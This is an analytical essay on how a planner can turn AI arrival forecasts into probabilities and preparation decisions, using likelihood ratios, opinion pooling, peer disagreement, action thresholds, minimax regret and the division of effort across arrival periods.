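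Many of the staff probably held their views on AI before they joined. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports an investor's estimate that the median employee has been there for about nine months. This is one outsider's estimate and doesn't show what anyone believed before joining, but if it's right, the job has had little time to form many employees' views. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that interviewers ask candidates a blunt question about money because the chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that some are applying for the wrong reasons. A company that turns away people who come for the money will tend to hire people who share its expectations of AI.

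Asking new employees the same question on their first day could help separate selection from inside information. If 80% of them already expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, 41 points of the 52-point gap would have existed before they saw anything inside the company. Without such data, the similar ratings of today's AI suggest that selection explains more of the gap than inside information does. Selection needn't mean bias, though, because people who know a lot about AI are more likely to apply.

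To use the 91%, the planner has to estimate what the staff would have answered if transformative AI weren't coming by the end of 2029. People who chose to work at a leading AI company would probably have given a very high figure even then, so the ratio is likely to be near the company head's 1.06. The planner would learn more if the same employees changed their minds from one year to the next.

### Several people with the same date

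Suppose four more researchers announce "by the end of 2029", each with a ratio of 1.5. If the five announcements are independent, the planner can multiply the ratios to get 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, which raises the estimate from 20% to about 65%. If the four are only repeating the original researcher, they add no evidence, and the planner should stay at 27%.

The speakers are independent if, to a planner who already knew whether transformative AI was coming by 2029, hearing one of them would reveal nothing more about what the other four would say. Real speakers are usually only partly independent, and the planner can then give each one the ratio their announcement has in light of those already heard. If that ratio is 1.5 for the original researcher and 1.1 for each of the others, the planner's estimate ends up at 35%.

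Colleagues' guesses are an obvious case of dependence. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes the *Washington Post* on how Amodei leads the company through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks to all staff. Guesses from 1,334 people who have all listened to the same talks aren't fully independent. Dependence can also cross organisations. At least one well-known forecaster says she now defers heavily on dates to engineers at two research groups, because they have more hands-on experience with the best systems. That may well make her forecasts better, but a planner who counts her and the engineers separately will count much of the same evidence twice.

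People who share data can still reach partly independent conclusions. Sarma and colleagues observe that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines. If five people could easily have interpreted METR's results differently, their agreement is stronger evidence than one opinion but weaker than five independent ones, because an error in the measurements would mislead them all.

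Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. This would reduce commercial incentives, but it wouldn't stop forecasters at separate institutes from reading each other's work. The planner still has to ask each speaker what would change their mind. If five people give the same answer, such as a correction to METR's estimate, they are probably relying on one source.

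### Combining stated probabilities

Sometimes the planner has several people's percentages instead of bare announcements. Morris's approach still applies, but the planner would have to judge how likely every combination of percentages was under each hypothesis. Christian Genest and James Zidek reviewed the simpler alternatives in *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986). The two best known are the *linear pool*, which is a weighted average of the probabilities, and the *logarithmic pool*, which for a yes-or-no event is a weighted geometric average of the odds. With two forecasters and weights that add up to 1:

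linear pool: probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂

logarithmic pool: odds = (odds₁)^w₁ × (odds₂)^w₂

Suppose one forecaster gives arrival by the end of 2029 a 2% chance, another gives it 50%, and the planner trusts them equally. The linear pool averages the probabilities, which gives 26%. The logarithmic pool takes the geometric average of the odds, which are 1/49 and 1. That gives odds of 1/7, or a probability of 12.5%. The logarithmic pool is lower because it gives more weight to confident forecasts, and odds of 49 to 1 against are much more confident than even odds. If either forecaster says 0%, the logarithmic pool is 0% whatever the other says, while the linear pool would still be 25% if the other says 50%.

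The methods also handle new evidence differently. Suppose something happens that both forecasters agree has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of arrival by 2029.

| Method | Before the evidence | Forecasters update, then the planner pools | The planner pools, then updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 26% | 44% | 58% |
| Logarithmic pool | 12.5% | 36% | 36% |

The order doesn't matter with the logarithmic pool, but it makes a 14-point difference with the linear one. The 44% is too low if the planner thinks one of the forecasters has the right probability but doesn't know which. The new evidence was more probable according to the forecaster who gave 50%, so that forecaster now deserves more than half the weight. If the planner adjusts the weights accordingly, the linear pool gives 58% in either order.

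An advantage of the linear pool is that its result doesn't depend on how the planner divides up the future. Say the planner gives three periods the original 20%, 35% and 45%, and a forecaster gives them 50%, 45% and 5%. A linear pool with equal weights gives 35% for arrival by the end of 2029, whether or not the later two periods are merged into "not by 2029". The logarithmic pool gives 37% with three periods and 33% with two, even though both people's forecasts are unchanged.

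Neither pool can produce a number outside the range of the forecasts that go into it, which is the biggest difference between pooling opinions and treating them as evidence. Suppose two forecasters both started at 20%, each found separate evidence, and each arrived at 40%. Both pools give 40%. But each forecaster's evidence must have had a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, so someone with both pieces should be at 64%. If the two had found the same evidence, 40% would be right. So a planner who averages forecasts without asking where they came from is more or less assuming that the forecasters share their evidence.

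The planner can also check the 27% by treating it as a linear pool, a weighted average of the planner's and the researcher's probabilities. If the researcher put the chance of arrival by the end of 2029 at 50%, moving from 20% to 27% would mean giving the researcher about a quarter of the weight.

### Whether the researcher deserves equal weight

A quarter may seem low, since the researcher has a good reputation and has probably thought about AI for longer than the planner. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), the philosopher Adam Elga defends a demanding answer to questions like this, the *equal weight view*. It concerns disagreements with an *epistemic peer*, someone you would have thought, before either of you had worked on the question, was as likely as you to get it right. He argues that when you discover that you disagree, you should still think that each of you is equally likely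 to be right.

Elga's main example is a close horse race. You and a friend who judges races as well as you do watch from equally good positions, and you disagree about which horse won. If you favoured your own verdict because it was yours, you could do the same in every later disagreement. After enough races, you would conclude that your friend had been wrong more often and that you were the better judge, which Elga considers absurd because you would never have checked a result.

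The equal weight view, as Elga states it, is about who is likely to be right and doesn't require any particular way of combining probabilities, though people often take it to mean that peers should average theirs. If the planner and the researcher averaged their estimates of 20% and 50%, both would end up at 35%.

A critic can reply that the view gives too little importance to the evidence itself. If the planner weighed the evidence correctly and the researcher didn't, it seems odd that the planner should have to move halfway towards the researcher's mistaken estimate. Elga's defenders can answer that the planner doesn't know which of them made the mistake, and that the researcher feels just as sure.

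Deciding who counts as a peer is harder. Elga discusses two people who disagree about abortion and about many related moral and factual questions. Each therefore already had reasons to think the other less reliable on the subject, so the equal weight view doesn't require them to meet halfway. Disagreements about arrival dates are often like that. People who expect an early date and people who expect a late one also disagree about what benchmark scores mean and how much other research will speed up as coding gets faster. Each side can therefore say that the other is wrong about the issues that ought to settle the date.

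Discounting people because they disagree with you on related questions makes it easy to dismiss anybody, since a person with an unusual view can always find related questions on which the other side seems wrong. A planner can guard against that by choosing the weights before hearing the dates. If the planner would have given a researcher half the weight last month, hearing the researcher guess 2029 isn't by itself a good reason to cut it to a quarter. Learning of a weak record on related forecasts or a financial interest would be a good reason.

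### Whether lasting disagreement calls for a broad distribution

The same reasoning leads some people to think that nearly everyone should have a broad arrival distribution, with substantial probability on both early and late dates. Well-informed people have disagreed about arrival dates for years, and new evidence has changed their estimates without bringing them closer together. To be confident in a narrow range, you would have to think that people whose estimates fall outside it are very unlikely to be seeing things more clearly than you. If they are your peers, they will be seeing things more clearly about half the time. They also come from different fields, with evidence and rules of thumb that no single person is well placed to judge.

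Many of the experts have broad distributions themselves. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions had the same right-skewed shape and overlapped a good deal. Someone could have combined the three into a wider distribution than any one of them might suggest, without deciding who was right.

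But whether combining experts' distributions produces a wider one depends on how you pool them. Suppose two experts' distributions are bell curves with a standard deviation of 4 years, one centred on 2030 and the other on 2050. (Real arrival distributions are skewed, but bell curves make the arithmetic easier.) An equal linear pool has two humps and a standard deviation of nearly 11 years. An equal logarithmic pool is a single bell curve centred on 2040, still with a standard deviation of 4 years, so it concentrates on years that both experts consider unlikely. The argument for breadth needs the linear pool, which seems the better choice here because the argument assumes that one of the experts may be right and we can't tell which.

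A forecaster with early dates has a different objection, which is that he doesn't think deferring to other experts moves him much towards later dates. Earlier in 2026 he gave about a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development within two and a half years, and 50% within five. Deference makes his distribution a little wider and its median later, but he says it also raises his probability for *very* early dates. He accepts that there is no consensus and that the arguments for his view aren't clear-cut, but still finds them good.

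The two positions are closer than they look. A person who gives 50% to the next five years still leaves 50% for later, which is a broad range, and full automation of AI research may come well before transformative AI. The remaining dispute is whether the people with later dates are his peers on this question. Somebody who has studied the evidence closely may have reason to say they aren't. The planner in the invented case has much less evidence, and so has more reason to keep a broad range.

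The same forecaster usually publishes figures close to what he would believe if he deferred to no one, to avoid what he calls "deference cascades". Suppose one forecaster privately puts the chance of arrival by 2029 at 60% and three others put it at 20%. Their private views average 30%. But if each of the three reads the first forecaster's figure and moves halfway toward it before publishing, the published figures are 60%, 40%, 40% and 40%, which average 45%. A planner who uses that average gives the first forecaster's opinion 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%, and the forecasters appear to agree more than they do.

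The planner should therefore ask the researcher for two figures, one based only on their own reading of the evidence and one that also takes other people's views into account. The first is the one to combine with other people's estimates, even though the second may be the researcher's best estimate.

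## Deciding which preparations the probability justifies

The planner now gives transformative AI a 27% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, up from 20% before the researcher's announcement. Both figures are too low to treat the date as settled, but a low probability can still justify preparing. People insure their houses against fires that are far less likely. Whether the extra seven percentage points should change the plan depends on what each preparation requires and how much harm it would prevent.

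### The action threshold

Suppose that arrival by the end of 2029 would cause a loss L if nobody had prepared, and that a preparation costing C would remove a share e of that loss. If p is the probability of arrival by then, a planner who doesn't prepare expects to lose pL. A planner who does prepare pays C whatever happens, and expects to lose a further p(1 − e)L. Preparing is the cheaper choice if

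C + p(1 − e)L < pL

which simplifies to

p > C / (eL)

The right-hand side is the preparation's *action threshold*, the probability above which it is worth its cost.

L has to be an average over the ways arrival could go. If arrival has a 95% chance of causing no loss and a 5% chance of causing a loss of 400, L is 20. The formula also assumes that if AI arrives after 2029, the planner will still have time to prepare later, so acting now gains nothing in that case.

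Here are three preparations that a government might consider. Each costs 1 unit and removes half the loss.

| Preparation | Loss (L) | Action threshold | Net benefit at 20% | Net benefit at 27% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A public team that can test AI systems for dangerous capabilities | 20 | 10% | +1.0 | +1.7 |
| An emergency benefit and retraining scheme for people who lose their jobs to AI | 8 | 25% | −0.2 | +0.08 |
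| Strict safety rules for AI developers, in force soon | 6 | 33% | −0.4 | −0.19 |

Sarma and colleagues discuss all three kinds of preparation, but the numbers are invented. Each loss is a multiple of the measure's own cost. Strict safety rules may well guard against a much bigger harm than a benefit scheme does, but they would also cost much more once the planner counts their effect on the industry.

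The researcher's guess changes only the decision about the benefit scheme. The testing team was already worth funding, and the safety rules still aren't worth adopting. At 27%, the scheme's expected net benefit is only 0.08, less than a tenth of its cost. So a guess matters to a plan when it moves the probability across a threshold, and even then the difference may be small.

The planner could have worked this out before hearing the researcher. Raising the probability from 20% to the benefit scheme's threshold of 25% moves the odds from 1:4 to 1:3, which requires a likelihood ratio of 1.33. Reaching the safety rules' threshold requires a ratio of 2, and dropping below the testing team's requires a ratio of 0.44 or less. Any ratio between 1.33 and 2 leads to the same three decisions, so there is little point in arguing over whether the ratio for the researcher's announcement is 1.5 or 1.7.

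Some campaigners want planners to set the deadline for preventing a catastrophe at the date by which transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving, instead of the median date. In the planner's original distribution, that date is 2028, and the median is 2035. This would apply a 10% threshold to every preparation. That threshold is right for the testing team, but it would also lead the planner to adopt safety rules whose expected benefit is smaller than their cost.

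### What "plausible" can settle

Calling the end of 2029 plausible doesn't specify its probability, and the base-rate estimates alone ranged from 0.3% to about 17%. At 0.3%, none of the three measures is worth its cost, and at 17%, only the testing team is. So a planner who knows only that the date is plausible can't decide about any of them.

Plausibility is enough to justify a preparation only when the threshold probability is very low. A preparation that halves the loss has a threshold of 0.3% if the loss is about 670 times the preparation's cost. Some preparations have thresholds that low, such as spending an afternoon deciding who would take charge in an emergency, but they tend to be small.

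*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, an online forum post, sets a slightly higher threshold, arguing that reasonable uncertainty should leave at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years, and that credible risks of human disempowerment or extinction warrant urgent research and precautions. A commenter objected that a sensible starting probability for any single decade is far below 1%, and saw almost no evidence for raising it. Even if the commenter is wrong, a 1% chance justifies only preparations that cost at most 1/200 of the loss they guard against, again assuming they prevent half of it. Some research would probably qualify, but the three measures above wouldn't.

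### Preparations that come too late or don't work

The share e is easy to overlook because people argue so much about p. The table sets e at 50% for the benefit scheme, assuming the scheme could start almost immediately. Sarma and colleagues think that better unemployment insurance and retraining would take years of legislative and administrative work. Suppose the scheme weren't ready until the end of 2028. The planner's distribution gives a 20% chance of arrival by the end of 2029, and 11 of those 20 percentage points fall before the scheme would be ready, so it would help in only 45% of the cases it was meant for. That cuts e from 50% to 22.5% and raises the threshold from 25% to about 56%. The researcher's guess would then no longer justify the scheme, unless the scheme also did some good if AI arrived later or not at all.

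Early arrival therefore makes preparation more urgent but leaves less time for it to work. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, puts the median for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody intervenes to slow development. At a probability of 50%, all three measures in the table would nominally pass their thresholds. But Jurkovic concludes that people in AI safety without technical skills should mostly switch to work that could produce results within 6 to 12 months, such as lobbying AI companies or the government of California for a pause. This is consistent with a short date, but if the date is wrong, people would be abandoning slower projects that might matter more if AI arrives in the 2030s.

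One sceptic of early arrival objects that we don't know enough about how AGI will be built to prepare for it usefully, and that the same effort will do far more good once we do. This objection is about e, the share of the loss a preparation removes, so it would still matter if the sceptic thought early arrival much more likely. If the testing team removed 5% of the loss instead of 50%, the probability needed to justify it would rise from 10% to 100%. The sceptic also wants some assurance that a preparation wouldn't backfire. If it did, e would be negative and no probability could justify it.

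This argument is stronger against some preparations than others. Someone who studies how to control a kind of AI that nobody has designed yet may well be wasting their time. But a benefit scheme for people who have lost their jobs works the same way whatever kind of AI replaced them. A testing team that practises on today's systems would also help a government gain the knowledge that the sceptic wants to wait for.

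### Planning without agreed probabilities

Sarma and colleagues instead propose scenario planning, in which governments prepare for early AGI as they do for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. They think governments can't wait for experts to agree, because the disagreement may last until events settle it. They also warn that planners tend to prefer comfortable futures that seem probable. Preparing for a harder scenario, they say, often produces tools that are useful in easier ones.

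The analogy works well for contingency plans, which have a low threshold because they take only some staff time. Suppose drafting the strict safety rules, without adopting them, takes staff time valued at 0.1 and would let the government act quickly enough to remove 10% of the loss of 6, or 0.6. The threshold for drafting is then 0.1/0.6, or about 17%, so the planner should have started drafting when the probability was 20%, even though adopting the rules isn't justified at 27%.

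The analogy is weaker for expensive preparations. A defence ministry can keep plans for dozens of wars, but it can't buy equipment for all of them, and it presumably considers how likely each war is when it decides what to buy.

One way to turn scenario planning into an exact rule is *minimax regret*, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. Sarma and colleagues don't propose it, but it fits their aim of finding strategies that do reasonably well in several plausible futures. The *regret* of a choice in a given scenario is how much worse it turns out than the best choice for that scenario. The planner finds the largest regret that each choice could lead to, then picks the choice for which this is smallest. For the safety rules, the table looks like this:

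| Choice | Regret if AI arrives by the end of 2029 | Regret if it arrives later or never | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the rules | 0 (loses 4, the best available) | 1 (loses 1, could have lost 0) | 1 |
| Don't adopt them | 2 (loses 6, could have lost 4) | 0 (loses 0) | 2 |

Adopting the rules has a smaller maximum regret than not adopting them, so a planner who follows minimax regret adopts them, while one who compares the 27% probability with the 33% threshold doesn't.

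Filling in the table doesn't require a probability, but using minimax regret has much the same effect as assuming one. The regret from failing to prepare for an early arrival is eL − C, and the regret from preparing unnecessarily is C. The first is larger whenever C/(eL) is below 50%. So in a table with two scenarios, minimax regret recommends exactly the preparations that would be worthwhile for someone who thought early arrival was 50% likely. That probability is much higher than the planner's 27%, and it would stay at 50% regardless of the researcher's announcement, or even if every expert agreed that the true figure was 2%.

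The planner also has to judge likelihood when deciding which scenarios to include in the table. Suppose we add one in which AI arrives late and the rules do serious damage in the meantime, for example by driving out small companies and blocking defensive uses of AI. If adopting the rules carries a regret of 4 in that scenario, that becomes their largest regret, and the planner should now reject them. The planner therefore has to decide whether the scenario is likely enough to include. Planners leave out countless scenarios that they can't strictly rule out, so in practice they must be using "plausible" to mean "above some unstated probability".

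Sarma and colleagues' own argument also depends partly on likelihood. They cite the shift towards earlier forecasts as one reason the possibility of transformative AI warrants serious contingency planning, and that shift would be irrelevant if only plausibility mattered.

Planners don't need to agree on a probability, only on which side of each threshold it falls. If three officials put the chance of arrival by the end of 2029 at 12%, 18% and 24%, all of them should fund the testing team, and none of them should yet pay for the benefit scheme or adopt the rules.

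### Whether caution costs much less than the alternative

PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI systems, thinks the possible loss is so large that the exact probability hardly matters. Its *Timelines to AGI* advises people to act as if AGI could be developed in the next few months, since human extinction is at stake, but acknowledges that experts' past predictions about AI were too optimistic. PauseAI's *communication strategy* asks members not to say that AGI will arrive in a certain number of years, and to appeal to the precautionary principle, the idea that people should err on the side of caution when the harm could be severe. PauseAI's position therefore depends on the claim that too much caution does far less harm than too little, and not on a guessed arrival date.

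The advice might only require a planner to keep in mind that AGI could arrive within months. It could also mean assuming that AGI will arrive that soon, but then the planner would have to give up every preparation that takes longer, probably including the testing team, which would be strange for a cautious policy.

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) makes a similar claim about regulation. Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, calls the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" beside those of regulating too little. She adds that badly designed rules would mostly slow AI down by accident, which she puts in the same category. If the loss is 1,000 times the cost of the rules, and the rules prevent half of it, they are justified at any probability above 0.2%. Someone who believes this would therefore support the rules whether the researcher's guess should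 raise the planner's estimate to 23% or 33%.

But writers disagree about how much harm stopping AI would do. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress currently depends on the momentum of investment, so a pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a long collapse in funding and interest. The writer also considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. If a pause does even half as much harm as the loss it is meant to prevent, and removes half of that loss, its threshold is 100%. Switching from one writer's view to the other's therefore moves the threshold from 0.2% to 100%, a far bigger change than any guessed date could make to the planner's probability.

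Neither writer's argument is conclusive. Even if a pause ended the investment boom, computer chips would presumably keep improving, so an AI winter might delay superintelligence by decades without preventing it. Grace also doubts that people would forget about a technology they thought was so valuable. But she compares stopping dangerous AI with failing to stop it, so her argument is less convincing for an ordinary safety rule that may not prevent a catastrophe at all.

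The heads of AI companies face the same dispute. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Dario Amodei's reasons for considering a pause infeasible and undesirable: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. The first is a reason to think e is low, since a pause prevents little harm if somebody else builds the system anyway. The benefits of AI raise C, and a good chance of building it safely lowers L. Lifland wants a pause partly to gain time for negotiating a slowdown with China, which would address the worry about e only if both sides kept to the agreement. Amodei and Lifland could therefore disagree about a pause even if they agreed on the arrival date.

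Sarma and colleagues expect that if transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the harm will be severe and easy to trace to the lack of preparation. If a government prepares in the 2020s and transformative AI doesn't arrive until 2050, they argue, it has mainly paid early for expertise and monitoring that it can use anyway. But they also point out that premature regulation does harm that is hard to see. Large companies can afford to comply more easily than start-ups, restrictions on open-source development concentrate power in a few laboratories, and nobody can count the inventions that people never tried to make. A planner who leaves these effects out will underestimate C. If the true value of C is twice the estimate, the probability needed to justify the measure also doubles.

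Money spent on preparing for AI can't be spent on present problems. In *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, the writer Cory Doctorow (2026) doesn't believe current methods will lead to intelligent machines, and calls worrying about what to do if they did "at best a distraction". A planner who gives early arrival a 27% chance won't accept that the worry is a distraction, but still has to compare each preparation with the best alternative use of the money. Suppose the unit spent on the benefit scheme could have done 1.5 units of good in hospitals. C then rises from 1 to 1.5 and the scheme's threshold rises to 37.5%, so the researcher's guess no longer justifies the scheme.

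Sarma and colleagues' sharpest objection is that appeals to lopsided costs can justify almost any amount of spending, because people can defend each further precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe. The formula limits this somewhat, since each precaution leaves less loss for the next one to prevent. The testing team reduces a loss of 20 to 10. A second preparation that has the same cost and halves the remaining loss would save 5, giving it a threshold of 20%. A third would save 2.5 and have a threshold of 40%, so a planner who puts the probability at 27% should stop after two. If the original loss were 1,000, however, the same planner would stop only after eight. The objection therefore still applies to anyone who can set the loss as high as they like.

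### Pascal's wager

In the extreme case where L is infinite, the action threshold is zero, and a planner should spend any amount to guard against arrival by 2029, however improbable it is. Blaise Pascal argued similarly that people should live as believers because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice. The same reasoning would require the planner to spend any amount to guard against every other imaginable disaster with an infinite loss. No budget could cover them all, and the formula would not help the planner choose between them.

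Critics of early preparation often suspect that it rests on Pascal's wager. In a 2025 online debate about whether AGI could arrive by 2032, a sceptic put the chance below 0.1% and thought it very unwise for people to plan their whole lives around such speculative scenarios. A safety researcher, who also expected AGI somewhat later than 2032, agreed that Pascal's wager is a bad argument, but thought it much worse to refuse to prepare for a threat because there is a slight chance that it *won't* happen. People keep heaters away from curtains, for example, even though a fire isn't guaranteed. He suggested that a 10% or even 1% chance is often enough to act on, and that a smaller chance sometimes is too, as with efforts to keep nuclear weapons away from terrorists.

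This reply works for the planner because a probability of 20% or 27% isn't tiny, and the losses in the table are 6 to 20 times the cost of the measures. The case for the testing team resembles Pascal's argument only in that it multiplies a probability by a loss.

The argument doesn't work against a sceptic who thinks the probability is tiny. At 0.1%, the testing team has an expected benefit of 0.01 for a cost of 1, so it would be worthwhile only if the loss were at least 2,000 times the cost. Somebody who expects human extinction will reply that the loss is far greater than that, but then the argument starts to resemble Pascal's wager. The two sides would first have to settle the probability, or at least agree that it is well above 0.1%.

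A planner can test whether a preparation is a Pascal's wager by recalculating its threshold without extinction, counting only more ordinary harms such as cyberattacks and lost jobs. If the probability still justifies the preparation, it isn't a Pascal's wager. If not, the preparation might still be a good idea, but the case for it depends on a very large loss that is hard to estimate, so the planner should want better evidence for the probability before spending much.

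### Preparations that pay off whatever the date

The formula so far gives a preparation no credit unless transformative AI arrives by the end of 2029. Many preparations do some good in any case. If B is the value of that good, the threshold becomes

p > (C − B) / (eL)

A benefit scheme for people who lose their jobs to AI could also help in an ordinary recession. If that extra benefit were worth half the scheme's cost, the scheme's threshold would fall from 25% to 12.5%, and the planner should have started it before the researcher's announcement. The announcement would then have changed none of the three decisions. If B is at least as large as C, the threshold is zero or below, and the planner can ignore arrival dates.

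Sarma and colleagues try to settle the argument about lopsided costs by favouring investments that are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or by an unexpected route. Their examples include technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, and forums for international coordination. By contrast, they think strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if arrival is close.

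Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) present a broader version of this idea in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think it will transform society only as fast as people and organisations can change. They reject both the view that superintelligence will overcome this limit and the view that existing institutions are fixed and technology must fit around them.

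Medicine is their main example. Some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. Others reply that AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues think the second group is right about the bottleneck but stops too early. They would also ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing, and how regulators might change their procedures. A faster trial system would also help with drugs discovered with today's AI or without AI, so B should include much of its benefit.

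They make a similar case for resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely only on aligning those models or keeping them out of the wrong hands. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) show in *Load-Bearing* why building resilience needn't wait for transformative AI. They warn that AI is already becoming integral to running critical infrastructure in the United States faster than operators can guard against the risks. A water company that keeps its manual controls working, for example, is better protected both if its AI system fails next year and if a far more capable system attacks it in 2029.

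Kapoor and colleagues' case still depends somewhat on dates. Institutional reform is slow and would come too late if AI overcame the usual obstacles within three years. Their evidence against such rapid change is that AI does much better on tasks with easily checked answers than on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers by leading AI agents. That finding is useful for judging the agents of 2026 but may not hold for those of 2028, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

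The planner should therefore keep B and e separate when judging reforms like these. Suppose a new system for clinical trials would take until 2032 to build. Its benefits to patients could easily justify its cost, without any need for the researcher's guess. But it wouldn't reduce the harm from AI that arrived by the end of 2029, so the planner couldn't count it as a preparation for that date.

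## Dividing effort among early and late arrival

The action threshold applies to one preparation at a time. A planner with a fixed budget also has to divide it between arrival by the end of 2029 and arrival later, because different dates call for different preparations. A clinical-trial system that takes until 2032 to build won't help with early arrival, and a contingency plan based on today's AI companies may be useless by 2040.

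Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, explains in *Broad Timelines* (2026) why it is a mistake to prepare only for the most likely arrival period. His example is Kokotajlo's distribution, in which the next American presidential term is the most likely one but has only a 35% chance. Someone who prepared only for that term would have nothing ready if transformative AI arrived under the current president, and would have made no use of the extra years if it arrived after the next term.

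Which period is most likely also depends on how the planner divides the timeline. The planner in the invented case now gives 27% to arrival by the end of 2029, 32% to 2030–2036 and 41% to later or never, so the last period is the most likely. If the planner split that last period at the end of 2050, the two parts would get 18% and 23%, and 2030–2036 would become the most likely period without any change in the planner's beliefs.

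Planning only for a date in the middle can leave people unprepared if transformative AI arrives early. In the podcast interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord imagines a town beside a volcano that some experts expect to erupt within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and earthworks to divert the lava in case it comes late. A town that prepared only for an eruption in year five might start on the earthworks and have no way to get people out if the volcano erupted within a year.

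### Weighting each period by probability and leverage

*Leverage* is how much good a unit of effort does if transformative AI arrives in a given period. A period's weight, w, is its leverage multiplied by the probability of arrival in that period. How the planner should turn weights into a budget depends on how quickly extra effort loses its value.

Suppose returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of the effort aimed at a period adds the same amount of good. If x is the effort aimed at each period, the expected good from the whole budget is

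w₁ log x₁ + w₂ log x₂ + w₃ log x₃

The next unit spent on a period then adds an amount proportional to w/x. If w/x were higher for one period than for another, the planner could do better by moving money to it. At the best split w/x is therefore the same for every period, which means that effort is proportional to weight:

a period's share = its weight / the sum of all the weights

If returns are constant instead, each unit of effort adds w however much the planner has already spent, so the planner should spend everything on the period with the largest weight.

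Here are the logarithmic shares for two opposite views of leverage:

| | By the end of 2029 | 2030–2036 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 27% | 32% | 41% |
| Leverage, if early work does more good | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| **Share of effort** | **48%** | **28%** | **24%** |
| Leverage, if late work does more good | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| **Share of effort** | **17%** | **31%** | **52%** |

All the leverage figures are invented. The figure for the last period must be an average that includes cases where transformative AI never arrives and preparing for it does no good.

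At the original probability of 20%, the planner would have given early arrival 38% of the effort on the first view of leverage and 12% on the second. The researcher's announcement raised that share by five to ten percentage points, while switching between the two views after the announcement changes it by 31. A planner who thinks late work does more good would have to raise the probability of arrival by 2029 to about 62% before giving early arrival 48% of the effort. Starting from 20%, that would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 6.5, compared with 1.5 for the announcement.

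Logarithmic returns are only an approximation. Cotton-Barratt, a researcher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that they are common in fields with many different problems, because people solve the easiest ones first. In the United States, for example, the number of newly approved drugs has grown roughly linearly while the resources for drug research have grown exponentially. He also says returns may fall more slowly in a young field, and cites a study that found returns closer to the square root of the resources invested. With square-root returns, shares would be proportional to the squares of the weights, and the planner's 48%, 28% and 24% would become 62%, 22% and 16%. Preparing for transformative AI is a young field, so the shares in the table may be too even.

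How to divide effort also depends on the size of the budget. A government can spend enough on one period to use up the best opportunities there, but one person choosing a career can't. That person's returns are close to constant, so they should usually pick the period where they can do the most good.

### The case for favouring early arrival

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote the leading comment on *Broad Timelines*. He agrees that an arrival distribution should be broad but thinks most people should focus on early dates anyway. One reason is that he finds early arrival fairly likely, but most of his argument is about leverage:

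- Fewer people will have worked on the problem if AI arrives soon, so each person's contribution counts for more.
- Less will have changed by then, so people can aim their work better.
- Early arrival is more dangerous, and most preparations do more good when the danger is greater.
- People think better about problems that are close and concrete.

The danger of early arrival is a reason to prepare for it only up to a point. If early arrival were almost certain to end in disaster whatever anyone did, preparing for it would achieve very little.

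The effect of having fewer people at work is the easiest to put into numbers. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years with safety work for AI that arrives 20 to 70 years away. With logarithmic returns, the value of an extra unit of early-focused work relative to late-focused work is

(chance of early / chance of late) × (relevance of today's work to early / to late) × (total work done by a late arrival / by an early one)

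He asked colleagues for estimates, and the medians gave 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3. They thought early arrival was less than a quarter as likely as late arrival, but that extra work to prepare for it was about three times as valuable, mainly because much more work would get done before a late arrival.

That model assumes that today's work doesn't attract more work later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that adding 1% to all the work ever done on a problem keeps the total 1% higher from then on. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already received, and the median estimate was that early arrival had received a third as much as late arrival. The ratio became 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes late-focused work about one and a half times as valuable as early-focused work. He expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models. The inputs were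 very uncertain, since only five people estimated the total amounts of work, and their answers ranged from 1.4 to 30. The lowest answer would have reversed the first model's conclusion.

A small difference in leverage can change a decision. A 2026 post on the blog Multiplier considers a student who could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make them 40% more effective in each year until the end of 2036. The post uses Greenblatt's rough estimates of when the most important decisions about AI will be made, which place 15% of the total importance before 2029, 45% in 2029–2036 and 40% later. The student gives up the 15% and gains 40% of the 45%, or 18%, so the degree is barely worth it.

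The post then gives work before 2029 three times the leverage of work in 2029–2036, and work after 2036 a third as much. With these figures, the period before 2029 has 44% of the total weight, and the degree is clearly a mistake. The author admits that the leverage figures might be totally wrong, but work before 2029 only has to have more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in 2029–2036 for the degree to stop being worthwhile.

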